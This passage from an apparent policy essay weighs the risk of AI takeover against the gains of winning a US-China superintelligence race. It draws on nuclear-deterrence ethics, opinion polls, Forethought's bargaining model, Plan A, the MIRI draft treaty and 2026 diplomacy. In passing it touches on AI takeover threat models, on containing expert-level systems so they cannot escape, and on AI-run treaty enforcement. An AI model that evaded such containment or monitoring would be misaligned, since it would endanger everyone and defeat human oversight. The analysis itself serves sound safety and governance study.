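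Kavka's rule of minimizing the chance of any disaster ignores how much worse one disaster is than the other. McMahan's rule favours the policy that makes the worse disaster less likely, unless it raises the probability of the lesser one by significantly more. Caution lowers the risk of takeover by 10 points but raises the probability of the rival's victory by 25, so his rule doesn't settle the matter. An adviser has to judge how bad each outcome is, and she should choose caution if takeover would be more than two and a half times as bad as defeat by the rival. Kavka conceded that if nuclear war was likely under deterrence, minimizing the disaster mattered more than avoiding every disaster. Anyone who puts the risk of takeover in the tens of per cent should take that concession seriously.

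McMahan also questions whether "better dead than red" respects liberty. People living under domination could still choose to die, but a nuclear war would take away the choice from those who would rather live. The same is true of a deadly AI takeover, except that a dictator with obedient superintelligence might be able to keep his victims alive against their will.

### A threat and an act

Deterrence differs morally from haste. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack, or blackmail leading to world domination, only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the attack came, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people. But intending to retaliate may prevent a serious offence without harming anyone, as Kavka (1987) points out in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear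 Deterrence*.

A state that races to superintelligence can't use this defence, because even if its plan succeeds, it builds the system and exposes everyone to the risk, whereas nobody fires a missile if deterrence succeeds. Some Catholic bishops in the 1980s accepted possession of nuclear weapons as a step towards disarmament while condemning their use. The closest equivalent for AI would be to stay ready to build superintelligence but hold back as long as rivals did. This readiness might discourage cheating on an agreement and, like a nuclear threat, would succeed only if nobody had to act on it.

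The contrast is only partial, because deterrence endangered people even while it worked. McMahan thought a nuclear war could easily start by accident, since false alarms were disturbingly frequent. He also described each side continuing its research for fear that the other would find a decisive advantage first. Neutral countries faced those dangers without having agreed to them.

However, recovery from a nuclear war was more likely than recovery from an AI takeover would be. When McMahan wrote his essay in 1983, most scientists seemed to think that extinction was unlikely, though he later noted that the theory of nuclear winter had raised the estimated risk. In both debates, there may be more than two options. *Quick and the Dead* (1958), published in the year of Russell's dispute with Hook, predicted that imaginative diplomacy would do more than arms.

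### People who do not exist yet

Future generations can't consent to either option. Some defenders of deterrence argued that if the risks were worth taking for ourselves, we needn't hesitate to take them for our descendants, who would lose nothing if deterrence failed because they would never exist.

McMahan replies with an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A change as large as world domination would alter who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. People born under a rival's rule, if their lives were worth living, couldn't complain that caution had made them worse off, because without it they would not have been born. Concern for particular future people therefore can't explain why their freedom matters. The explanation has to be impersonal, and McMahan thinks that in impersonal terms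 it matters more that future people exist than that they live free of Soviet domination.

He adds that this is especially true because Soviet domination wouldn't last forever. Those who expect AI to make tyranny permanent can't rely on that assumption, so they have to ask whether life under permanent tyranny would still be worth living, and for how many people.

McMahan also argues that creating good lives matters at least somewhat. It seems wrong to create a person who will have an utterly miserable life, and the best explanation is that this would be bad for that person. If so, creating someone with a good life must benefit that person, and people generally have some reason to benefit others. McMahan rejects the objection that no act is wrong unless it is worse for somebody, citing a policy that slightly improves the lives of people today but greatly lowers the quality of life in the distant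 future. Because the policy also changes who is born, it is worse for nobody, yet it still seems wrong.

Suppose humanity could either live on one planet or settle a second, which would double the number of future people. Staying on one planet would deny life to as many people as extinction on that planet would, but extinction seems far worse. McMahan thinks this is because extinction would also end the development of human culture and rob present lives of much of their meaning. Someone who agrees should think that losing the whole future is more than twice as bad as losing half of it, even if she otherwise values the future in proportion to its size. In effect, she sets M, the worth of a misaligned future, below 0, which lowers the break-even risk.

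### What people tell pollsters

American opinion gives limited support to the claim that a government's own people want it to win the race. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of American adults said that AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that the interviews took place on 24–28 September and that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans chose "too fast".

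A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults, taken on 16–18 September, found more support for competition. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but people generally wanted development to slow down, and very few wanted it to stop. Those wishes are compatible if China slows down too, or if the United States is far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead.

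Earlier polls also found a preference for caution. Several of them come from the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a more cautious path:

- In 2023, 72 per cent of 1,001 American voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.
- Later that year, 63 per cent of voters in a survey of 1,118 Americans said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*.
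- In June 2024, the institute asked 1,040 Americans how the United States should use its lead. Half wanted to use it to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, and 23 per cent wanted to build one as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over Beijing, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*.

In another poll, from 2025, 77 per cent of respondents wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress (The Daily Beast, *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 2025). But the poll's question was about rushing and making mistakes, and a mistake could mean nothing worse than a faulty product.

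None of these questions gave people a probability of AI takeover and asked how much larger a share of the future would make it acceptable. A better survey would describe both options with numbers and ask for the highest added risk people would accept. It would also have to include people outside the United States, such as a Zambian farmer, whose answers matter at least as much. All six polls questioned only Americans, who might receive the larger share.

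Even a perfect survey wouldn't amount to consent, because a majority of Americans can't waive the rights of the minority, let alone those of foreigners. Polls are better evidence of refusal, since people can reasonably refuse a risk that nobody has explained but need to understand it before they can properly accept it. A government that speeds up AI development while most of its citizens say it is already too fast can't plausibly claim that they have agreed to the risk.

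### A fairer share for weaker nations

Weaker nations have reason to fear cautious AI development as well as hasty development, since an agreement between the great powers might leave them with almost nothing. The forum post *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?* raises the concern that the harm to them would begin much sooner. If the United States needs China and Russia to cooperate on AI, it may stop objecting to what they do to Taiwan, Tibet or Ukraine.

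Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious agreement gives the United States and China 49.5 per cent of the future each and everyone else 1 per cent, with a 10 per cent risk of takeover. A riskier arrangement divides the future equally among the three groups. On the logarithmic scale, where each group's present resources and takeover both count as 0 and the whole future counts as 6, the value of each great power's share falls from about 5.7 to 5.5, while the value of the share held by everyone else, about four fifths of humanity, rises from 4 to about 5.5.

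| Whose interests count (illustration) | Highest acceptable added risk |
|---|---|
| Only people outside the two powers | about 25 percentage points |
| Everyone, equally | about 19 |
| One outsider's gain against one American's or Chinese person's loss | about 11 |
| Only Americans and Chinese people | none |

The third row shows the contractualist comparison in pairs, and its figure would be higher if complaints from people with less counted for more. On the same scale, someone who counts everyone equally should accept no risk to let one great power take the other's half, since the loser's people would lose far more than the winner's would gain. Fairness for weaker nations is therefore a much better reason to take a risk than national advantage. Most of the people who would bear the added risk would also share in the gain.

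Consent is still a problem because the risk would not stop at the borders of the countries that accept it. Zambia's government might accept the riskier arrangement on its people's behalf, but it couldn't do so for a neighbouring country that refused or for people not yet born. Americans and Chinese people would face more danger and get a smaller share. They would have a serious complaint about the danger, even if they had little reason to complain about losing an unfair advantage.

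Even 1 per cent of the future in this example is ten thousand times what the weaker nations have today, and it gives them 4 of the 5.5 points they would get from an equal third. The weaker nations' strongest claim is to a secure minimum. If the great powers could guarantee that minimum without more countries building superintelligence, most of the reason for accepting the extra risk would disappear.

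## Agreements that divide control without a race

Weaker nations would have to get a secure minimum share through an agreement, and an agreement between the great powers might also remove most of their reasons to accept a higher risk of AI takeover. A state has to choose between a lower risk and a division of control it can accept only if no available option offers both.

Suppose the two rivals in the first illustration could agree to divide the future equally and develop superintelligence with the cautious option's 5 per cent risk of takeover. The table adds this third option. On the earlier logarithmic scale, the whole future counts 6, half counts 5.7, and defeat and takeover both count 0.

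| Option (illustration) | Own state, logarithmic value | Rival, logarithmic value | Own state, proportional value, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.50 |
| Hasty | 3.9 | 1.2 | 0.65 |
| Equal division | 5.4 | 5.4 | about 0.48 |

On the logarithmic scale, both states do much better by sharing. The stronger one gives up a 65 per cent chance of everything for a 95 per cent chance of half, and half is worth nearly as much as the whole. In the last column, an adviser who thinks a rival's future is worthless and values her own side's resources without diminishing returns still prefers haste. An agreement would have to give her side about 68 per cent of the future to change her mind.

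### Why both sides might settle for half

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026) analyzes when two rivals should want such a deal. In its example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1. Each country values resources by their base-10 logarithm, so 1 unit has a value of 0, 100 units have a value of 2, and 10,000 units have a value of 4.

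If the odds are even, the race has an average value of 2 for each side, the same as receiving 100 units for certain. An equal split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as many.

Both should in fact accept any division that gives each of them more than 100 units. The other 9,800 are the surplus, which they can divide however they like. More generally, a state with probability *q* of winning should accept no less than 10^(4*q*) units. The surplus shrinks as one side pulls ahead:

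| United States' chance of winning | Least it should accept | Least China should accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | about 3,980 | about 2.5 | about 6,020 |
| 95% | about 6,310 | about 1.6 | about 3,690 |
| 99% | about 9,120 | about 1.1 | about 880 |

As the leader's chance of winning rises, it needs a larger share to accept a deal, because it is giving up a better gamble. The follower needs less, but its demands were small to begin with, so this frees up very little. Both sides will accept an even split as long as neither needs more than 5,000 units, which requires each side's chance of winning to be between about 8 and 92 per cent. Outside that range, some deal is still better for both than a race, but the split has to be uneven.

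Forethought also argues that the two sides should settle early, even if one is already ahead. If they are rational and share the same information, their best guess about tomorrow's odds is today's odds. Suppose the United States has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and next year's news is equally likely to move this to 85 or 95 per cent. The surplus would rise to about 7,480 units at 85 per cent and fall to about 3,690 at 95 per cent. The average is about 5,590, roughly 430 less than today's surplus. The leader may still be tempted to hold out for better terms, but the follower can offer it a larger share of the surplus now and still be better off than if it waited.

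The example leaves out the risk of AI takeover. If sharing lowers that risk, it becomes more attractive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that takeover would leave each side with 1 unit, and that its probability is 15 per cent in a race and 5 per cent under a deal. A leader that was otherwise certain to win would value the race at 3.4 and an equal split at about 3.5, so it should accept half even though its rival had no chance of beating it.

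This result depends heavily on two of the assumptions. The first is that the rivals agree about the odds. If each believed it had a 95 per cent chance of winning, each would demand about 6,310 of the 10,000 units and there would be no deal. The second is that both have diminishing returns. A state that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would value the even gamble at 5,000.5 units and the equal split at 5,000, so it would gain nothing from insuring against a loss. It would need another reason to want the deal, such as a lower risk of takeover or war.

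### Giving an autocracy a permanent share

A deal like this could guarantee a dictatorship half of the galaxies forever. But if each side is equally likely to win the race, the dictatorship's expected share is also half, since it has a 50 per cent chance of getting everything. An equal split raises its expected share only if it would probably have lost the race. If the United States had an 80 per cent chance of winning, splitting equally would raise China's expected share from 20 to 50 per cent. Ignoring the risk of AI takeover, someone who set *r* at −1 would value the race at 0.6 and the split at 0.

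That is a good reason for a leader to refuse an equal split, but the leader could offer an unequal one. At those odds, the United States should accept anything above about 1,585 units in Forethought's example, and China should accept anything above about 6. Both would gain from dividing the future 80 to 20, without changing their expected shares.

Forethought prefers two powers to one even from an impartial point of view, because a single autocrat could impose his values on everyone and leave them no other society to move to. With two powers, people can compare their systems, and the powers can make moral trades, in which each gives up something it cares little about for something it values more. For example, a power that wanted only to build monuments might agree to treat its digital workers well in return for a few more star systems.

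The agreement could also limit what an owner may do with its share. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a scenario for settling space in which slavery and torture are banned. Suppose a rival's unrestricted rule would be worth −0.5 because of its cruelty, and a ban that held would raise this to 0.3. An equal split would then be worth 0.65 instead of 0.25. A right to leave would protect people from some abuses the ban missed, and a ruler might treat his subjects better for fear of losing them.

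These rights would be hard to write down and harder to enforce. Somebody has to decide what counts as torturing a digital mind. People who want to leave need transport and a place that will take them, and a ruler with obedient AI could raise children never to want to leave. Checking compliance would require inspectors in the rival's territory, and the rival would presumably insist on inspectors in ours. An adviser should raise her estimate of *r* only for rights she expects somebody to be able to check.

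### Keeping the bargain

States keep many treaties because breaking them would damage their reputation or bring sanctions. Neither threat would do much to deter a state that expects cheating to give it power over everyone who might punish it. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers several possible solutions to this problem.

With balanced growth, both sides expand at the same rate, and each responds if the other grows too fast. This can work if each can see what the other has, no single violation is decisive, and both are patient enough to prefer continued cooperation to a quick gain. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited defences because each side was less tempted to attack while it remained vulnerable. Rivals in AI might similarly each leave the other some means of disabling its rival's data centres.

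Plan A would also limit economic growth to one doubling a year, to prevent the kind of divergence in Alexander's example of the American and Chinese economies. But balanced growth won't keep control divided if a state can secretly build something that immediately decides the contest.

A time limit makes it easier to sign a treaty whose consequences nobody understands. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable Antarctica would be. Rivals might begin by dividing only the resources they expect to use within twenty years.

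When a temporary treaty is renegotiated, the side that has become weaker could get a smaller share. In Forethought's example, if the odds had moved to 95 to 5 in America's favour by then, China could hope for between 2 and 3,690 units, compared with 5,000 under a permanent equal split. Both sides would foresee this and might race to be stronger when the treaty expired. A clause could keep the old division in force until both agreed to change it, but that would make the treaty nearly permanent.

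AI might let states make stronger commitments. Each state could give an AI system control of part of its arsenal, to retaliate against cheating even when its human leaders no longer saw any point in it. Each state could also install a system that would damage its own side for breaking the agreement. Or the two states could build an impartial military force, run by AI systems bound to the treaty. Forethought suggests that a jointly designed AI might be tamper-proof and easy to check, whereas in the past states would have been tempted to seize control of any such world police.

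Anyone who could build that AI would already have solved a large part of the alignment problem. If they were wrong about its alignment, they would have given a misaligned system an army. So AI enforcement can't help much with a deal meant to gain time for alignment research, though it might help with a later deal about the galaxies. Until then, the parties have to rely on inspection and balanced growth. Forethought is fairly unsure whether such a high-stakes deal is possible, but more hopeful than not.

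Forethought also worries that people will sign away too much before they understand the terms. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders got rich. For private deals, Forethought suggests capping stakes at, say, 10 per cent of a person's eventual claim. States could similarly divide a small part of the future now and the rest later, though they would lose some of the insurance.

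### Three designs

Dividing the galaxies makes AI safer only if the parties also change how they develop it. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published as a recommendation in July 2026, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In November 2025, MIRI's governance team drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would stop progress towards superintelligence. The major powers could also develop frontier AI together, an idea Forethought attributes to Goldstein and Salib (2025).

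| | Plan A | MIRI draft | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of misalignment | Falls if roughly a decade of slower work is enough | Falls furthest, for as long as the halt lasts | Falls only if the partners use the end of their race to slow down |
| Shares | Followers catch up, then everyone grows at similar rates | Nobody pulls ahead, and the division stays open | Partners control the same system, and outsiders depend on them |
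| Verification | Inspectors track chips and monitor data centres | Inspectors also monitor research | Partners see the shared work, but must still look for secret projects |

*Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write the plan, describes a deal that should work even if each side cheats as much as it can. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and power use, and move them to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of these chips. If one side hid the remaining 1.5 per cent and used them all to build a dangerous AI, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

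The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that it would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

Companies would keep training models, but only up to a capability limit that both countries raised at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would pause at the level of top human experts and use those systems for alignment research, inside data centres built to keep them from escaping. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely.

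Plan A nevertheless aims to finish within a decade or two. Treaties break down. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, three years after its suspension, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Better algorithms and chips would also make inspection harder. If a university's computers could one day train a dangerous model, inspectors who watched only the giant data centres would miss it.

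Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of adoption. Kokotajlo compares the roughly 15 per cent chance of catastrophe that would remain even if it were adopted to playing Russian roulette with everyone. According to Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*, he has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

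An adviser therefore can't treat Plan A as an option her government can simply choose. But even a small chance of it affects the value of rushing. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent without a deal, in line with Kokotajlo's pessimism, and 15 per cent with one. A 20 per cent chance of Plan A would reduce the total risk to 43 per cent. If rushing eliminated that chance, it would add 7 percentage points to the risk, even if no one skipped any tests. That would use up all of the break-even risk for someone with *r* at 0.8 in the earlier illustration.

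Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the plan avoids the hardest part of the bargaining. The plan attracts China by giving Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions the United States is least likely to make. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

Forethought's example suggests there should be terms both countries prefer to a race, but it doesn't show that an American president could get them through Congress. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He also thinks Americans have a selfish reason to accept a deal while they are ahead, because superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, would be useful in a domestic power struggle and so is a danger to their own democracy.

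Kokotajlo cites the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent. The two countries had been close to enemies, and Soviet spies were trying to steal the secrets of the Manhattan Project, yet their staffs were in constant contact about who would attack where. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials working together in the same way. But the wartime allies shared an enemy in 1941, and many people in the American and Chinese governments don't yet see AI as one.

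**The MIRI draft agreement** would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. People could keep using existing AI systems, but developers couldn't train new ones at anything like today's scale.

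Because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, the draft also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence or makes verification harder. Inspectors can count chips but can't directly observe research ideas, so enforcing this restriction would depend on interviews and whistleblowers. It is also the part of the draft most likely to block harmless work.

The halt would have to cover every country. MIRI's team estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. So the two countries, at first the only members of an executive council, would use benefits, sanctions and, if necessary, the disruption of foreign projects to bring everyone else in.

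The draft doesn't specify who should get what in the long run. Nobody would gain a decisive advantage from AI while the halt held. Of the three designs, this one is the most attractive to people who want to settle the shares after solving alignment, because it leaves the most undecided. It may also be the shortest-lived. A halt of several decades would have to survive many elections and at least a few crises, and its members would gain less from it than the members of Plan A, who would be getting very rich.

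If American and Chinese researchers built a system together in a joint laboratory, neither country could fall behind the other by pausing to test it. Both would learn of any breakthrough or dangerous fault at the same time. Forethought sees this as one form of merging, in which states combine functions until they depend too much on each other to fight, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and currency.

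A shared project might still be reckless. Its governments could be impatient for cures and growth, and no competing laboratory would be there to point out the project's mistakes. MIRI's team objects to plans that put international bodies in charge of building superintelligence, because those bodies don't know how to align it either. The governments would also have to settle whose orders the system should obey when the United States and China disagree. If either could command it alone, each would have reason to seize it first. Requiring both to agree would lower the risk of a coup, but the system would be useless in a dispute, and each country might keep a secret project in reserve.

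### Spreading control more widely

All three designs start with two powers. Including more people can make the division fairer, but the effect on risk depends on what the newcomers receive.

Several projects racing without a common limit are more dangerous than one. If each of five had an independent 4 per cent chance of causing a takeover, the total risk would be about 18 per cent. Competition would also raise each project's risk, as it does in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Plan A's shared ceiling is meant to remove that pressure. The hope, quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), is for "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely". If the ceiling held, a company would gain little by cutting corners, and systems from one company could monitor those from another for misbehaviour.

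Publishing a model's weights, known as open release, reduces the pressure to race for the model's abilities because anyone can then download them. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how China is already courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

But nobody can recall a published model. If it turns out to be more dangerous than its developers thought, or someone later finds a way to improve it with few resources, every copy is a danger. Releasing models well below the dangerous level spreads benefits at little risk, but a ceiling on capabilities would be very unlikely to hold if someone released a model that could help build its own successor.

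Plan A would also make public how companies train their models, so that outsiders could find flaws and see what values each company was giving its systems. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* sums up the appeal in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". But published methods would also help anyone with hidden chips, and they are as hard to take back as published weights, so publishing makes most sense after inspectors have found nearly all of those chips.

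In multilateral development, other countries join a shared project instead of starting their own. This lowers the risk if it replaces projects that would otherwise have raced. A country with its own scientists inside the project also has less reason to fear what it is building. Sharing the project raises the risk if new members take what they learn home and start rivals. A middle power like France, which could plausibly build frontier AI, is therefore worth more to the project as a member than a country that couldn't, even though both have an equally good claim to a share.

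Guarantees to smaller states do not add AI developers. Plan A would offer other countries access to its AI systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth, but no real vote. The MIRI draft offers security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

Such offers could be generous while taking little from the great powers. If the United States and China each gave up 5 of their 50 percentage points, everyone else would have 10. On the logarithmic scale, the value of each great power's share would fall by less than 0.05, while the value of everyone else's share would rise from 0 to 5. If the cautious option carries a 10 per cent risk of takeover, and takeover is assigned a value of 0, each great power should make the offer if doing so would cut that risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points, for instance by persuading other states to admit inspectors.

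The promise would still need protection. Smaller states could ask to receive their share in stages from the start, rather than wait for galaxies that a victorious superpower might decide to keep. They might also need a rule against selling it, since a government in a debt crisis could easily sell, as most Russians did with their privatization vouchers.

### Where American and Chinese talks stand

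By late November 2026, the two governments had agreed to much less than any of these designs would require. Their statements can sound more ambitious than they are, because the Trump administration calls all artificial intelligence "super intelligence".

Roytburg reported on 24 September that the United States and China had just held their first AI dialogue. Within two days they had announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. Both governments promise to exchange views on "risks and benefits", but Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue.

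Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel can work, each government has to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which ones are serious enough to pass on. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. The channel could keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't slow AI development in either.

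On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would be useful for any later ceiling because the parties would need the same way to tell whether a model had reached it. Six days later, the US government tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

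Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). This agreement would seem to rule out the AI-run treaty force that Forethought imagines, or at least require a human in its chain of command. Bessent added that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

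VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the written statements from the meeting don't mention the military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

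The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win, but reports no details of what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start. VOA reports that earlier that week in Shenzhen, he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

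Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support. He told a panel that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. In Forethought's example, both sides gain most from a deal when the race is close. McGuire's remark fits the case where they disagree about their odds of winning, and each would rather keep racing than accept what the other thinks is fair.

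None of the commitments announced so far involves counting chips, inspecting data centres or limiting training. Trump and Xi are likely to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

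## A worked judgement, and how past ones went wrong

Suppose an adviser has to judge a proposal to develop superintelligence faster. The numbers here are invented. Under the cautious option, the risk of AI takeover is 15 per cent, and if there is no takeover, her country has a 50 per cent chance of leading. Moving faster raises the risk to 25 per cent and that chance of leading to 65 per cent. The leader gets 90 per cent of the future and the other side 10 per cent. An AI takeover is valued at 0.

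If there is no takeover, her country's expected share under caution is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.50. Under haste it is 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1, or 0.62. The rival gets the rest, and each unit of it is worth *r*. The expected values are therefore:

- Cautious option: 0.85 × (0.50 + 0.50r) = 0.425 + 0.425r
- Hasty option: 0.75 × (0.62 + 0.38r) = 0.465 + 0.285r

Haste is ahead by 0.04 if the rival's future is worthless (*r* = 0), but caution gains 0.14 relative to haste as *r* rises to 1, so haste is better only if *r* is below about 0.29. The break-even formula is consistent with this. Haste adds 10 percentage points of risk, and she could accept about 16 at *r* = 0 but only about 6 at *r* = 0.5.

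Now suppose the two sides could also agree to an enforceable equal split, with a 10 per cent risk of takeover. The split's value is 0.90 × (0.50 + 0.50r), or 0.45 + 0.45r, and haste beats it only if *r* is below about 0.09. The split gives her country the same expected share as caution does, with less risk.

She isn't sure what kind of regime the rival would become, so she sets *r* to 0.44, the average from the earlier mixture of good, bad and terrible futures. The split is then worth about 0.65, caution 0.61 and haste 0.59.

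### Changing one number at a time

These values are close, so she needs to know which mistakes would matter. Each row below changes only one input.

| Change (illustration) | Haste beats caution if r is below | Haste beats the split if r is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Haste carries a 20% risk | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Haste carries a 30% risk | 0.06 | −0.09 |
| Caution gives a 40% chance of leading | 0.52 | 0.09 |
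| Caution gives a 60% chance of leading | −0.39 | 0.09 |
| Haste gives an 80% chance of leading | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Haste gives a 55% chance of leading | −0.25 | −0.43 |
| The leader gets everything | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| The leader gets 70% | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Takeover counts 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Takeover counts −0.5 | −0.07 | −0.36 |

At *r* = 0.44, three of these changes make haste better than caution: a 20 per cent risk under haste, a 40 per cent chance of leading under caution, and an 80 per cent chance of leading under haste. Experts' estimates of such figures differ by much more than the five to fifteen points involved. None of the ten changes makes haste better than the split.

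But the split may not be available. Suppose that if she tries to negotiate and fails, her country returns to the cautious option with only a 40 per cent chance of leading, because it has lost time. At *r* = 0.44, trying is still better than haste if the chance of success is above about 22 per cent. At *r* = 0.2, the chance would have to be above about 79 per cent.

She should also ask whether her country has a use for so much of the future. On the earlier logarithmic scale, where the whole future counts as 6, caution scores about 4.7, haste 4.2 and the split 5.1, counting only her own side's resources. Haste is the worst option even for a nation that cares nothing about its rival, because the losing side would still get a tenth of the future, while an AI takeover would leave it with none.

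### Consent and third parties

Even if the figures favoured haste, the adviser's government would have to justify the danger to everyone else. If the Zambian farmer would live equally well whichever side led, haste lowers the expected value of her future by about 12 per cent. If her future is worth 0.8 with the adviser's country leading, haste improves her prospects only if it is worth less than about 0.31 with the rival leading. The rival's citizens have a stronger complaint, since haste cuts their expected share by a third.

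The split also does better by this test. A citizen of the adviser's country who values the rival's future at 0 would lose 0.015 by accepting the split instead of haste. The farmer would lose 0.12, eight times as much, if the adviser's government chose haste instead of the split. Nobody has asked the farmer about the split either, and it still exposes her to a 10 per cent risk, so she could fairly demand a guaranteed minimum in return.

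Self-defence doesn't justify the proposal if the split is available, because her country would then have a less dangerous way to avoid living under the rival. If the split isn't available and *r* is very low, the self-defence argument is much stronger, but it depends on whether the estimates are reliable. Governments have made serious mistakes with estimates like these.

### Igniting the atmosphere

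In the summer of 1942, American physicists planning the atomic bomb faced a choice much like the adviser's. Edward Teller noticed that the heat of an explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air that could burn the whole atmosphere. But if the Americans stopped, Germany might get the bomb first. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, later recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a chance of ending humanity (quoted in Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

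That puts Compton on Russell's side of the later "red or dead" debate, but we can't tell from a ranking of two disasters how much risk of the worse one to accept. People often cite a threshold for that risk. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives Buck's figure as one in three million, a ninth as large.

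There may never have been a threshold. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was impossible. Philip Ball, who wrote the Nautilus article, wonders how much of Buck's interview took place, since many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

The threshold would also be strange to copy. Suppose the bomb was certain to decide whether the Allies or the Nazis ruled the world, and that extinction has a value of 0. A limit of three in a million then implies that a Nazi future is worth 99.9997 per cent as much as a free one. Someone might still choose such a low limit because they thought extinction was vastly worse than 0, or because checking the danger would take little time. The physicists checked it immediately, and their calculations convinced even Teller that the reaction couldn't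 sustain itself.

Ord is glad the physicists took the danger seriously but isn't satisfied with how they checked it. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, and the physicists had reason to want a reassuring answer, since the bomb would greatly benefit their country. Ord also doubts that one nation, let alone a handful of its scientists, should decide for the rest of humanity whether the checks were thorough enough.

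A later mistake shows why this matters. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 5 megatons. It yielded three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing.

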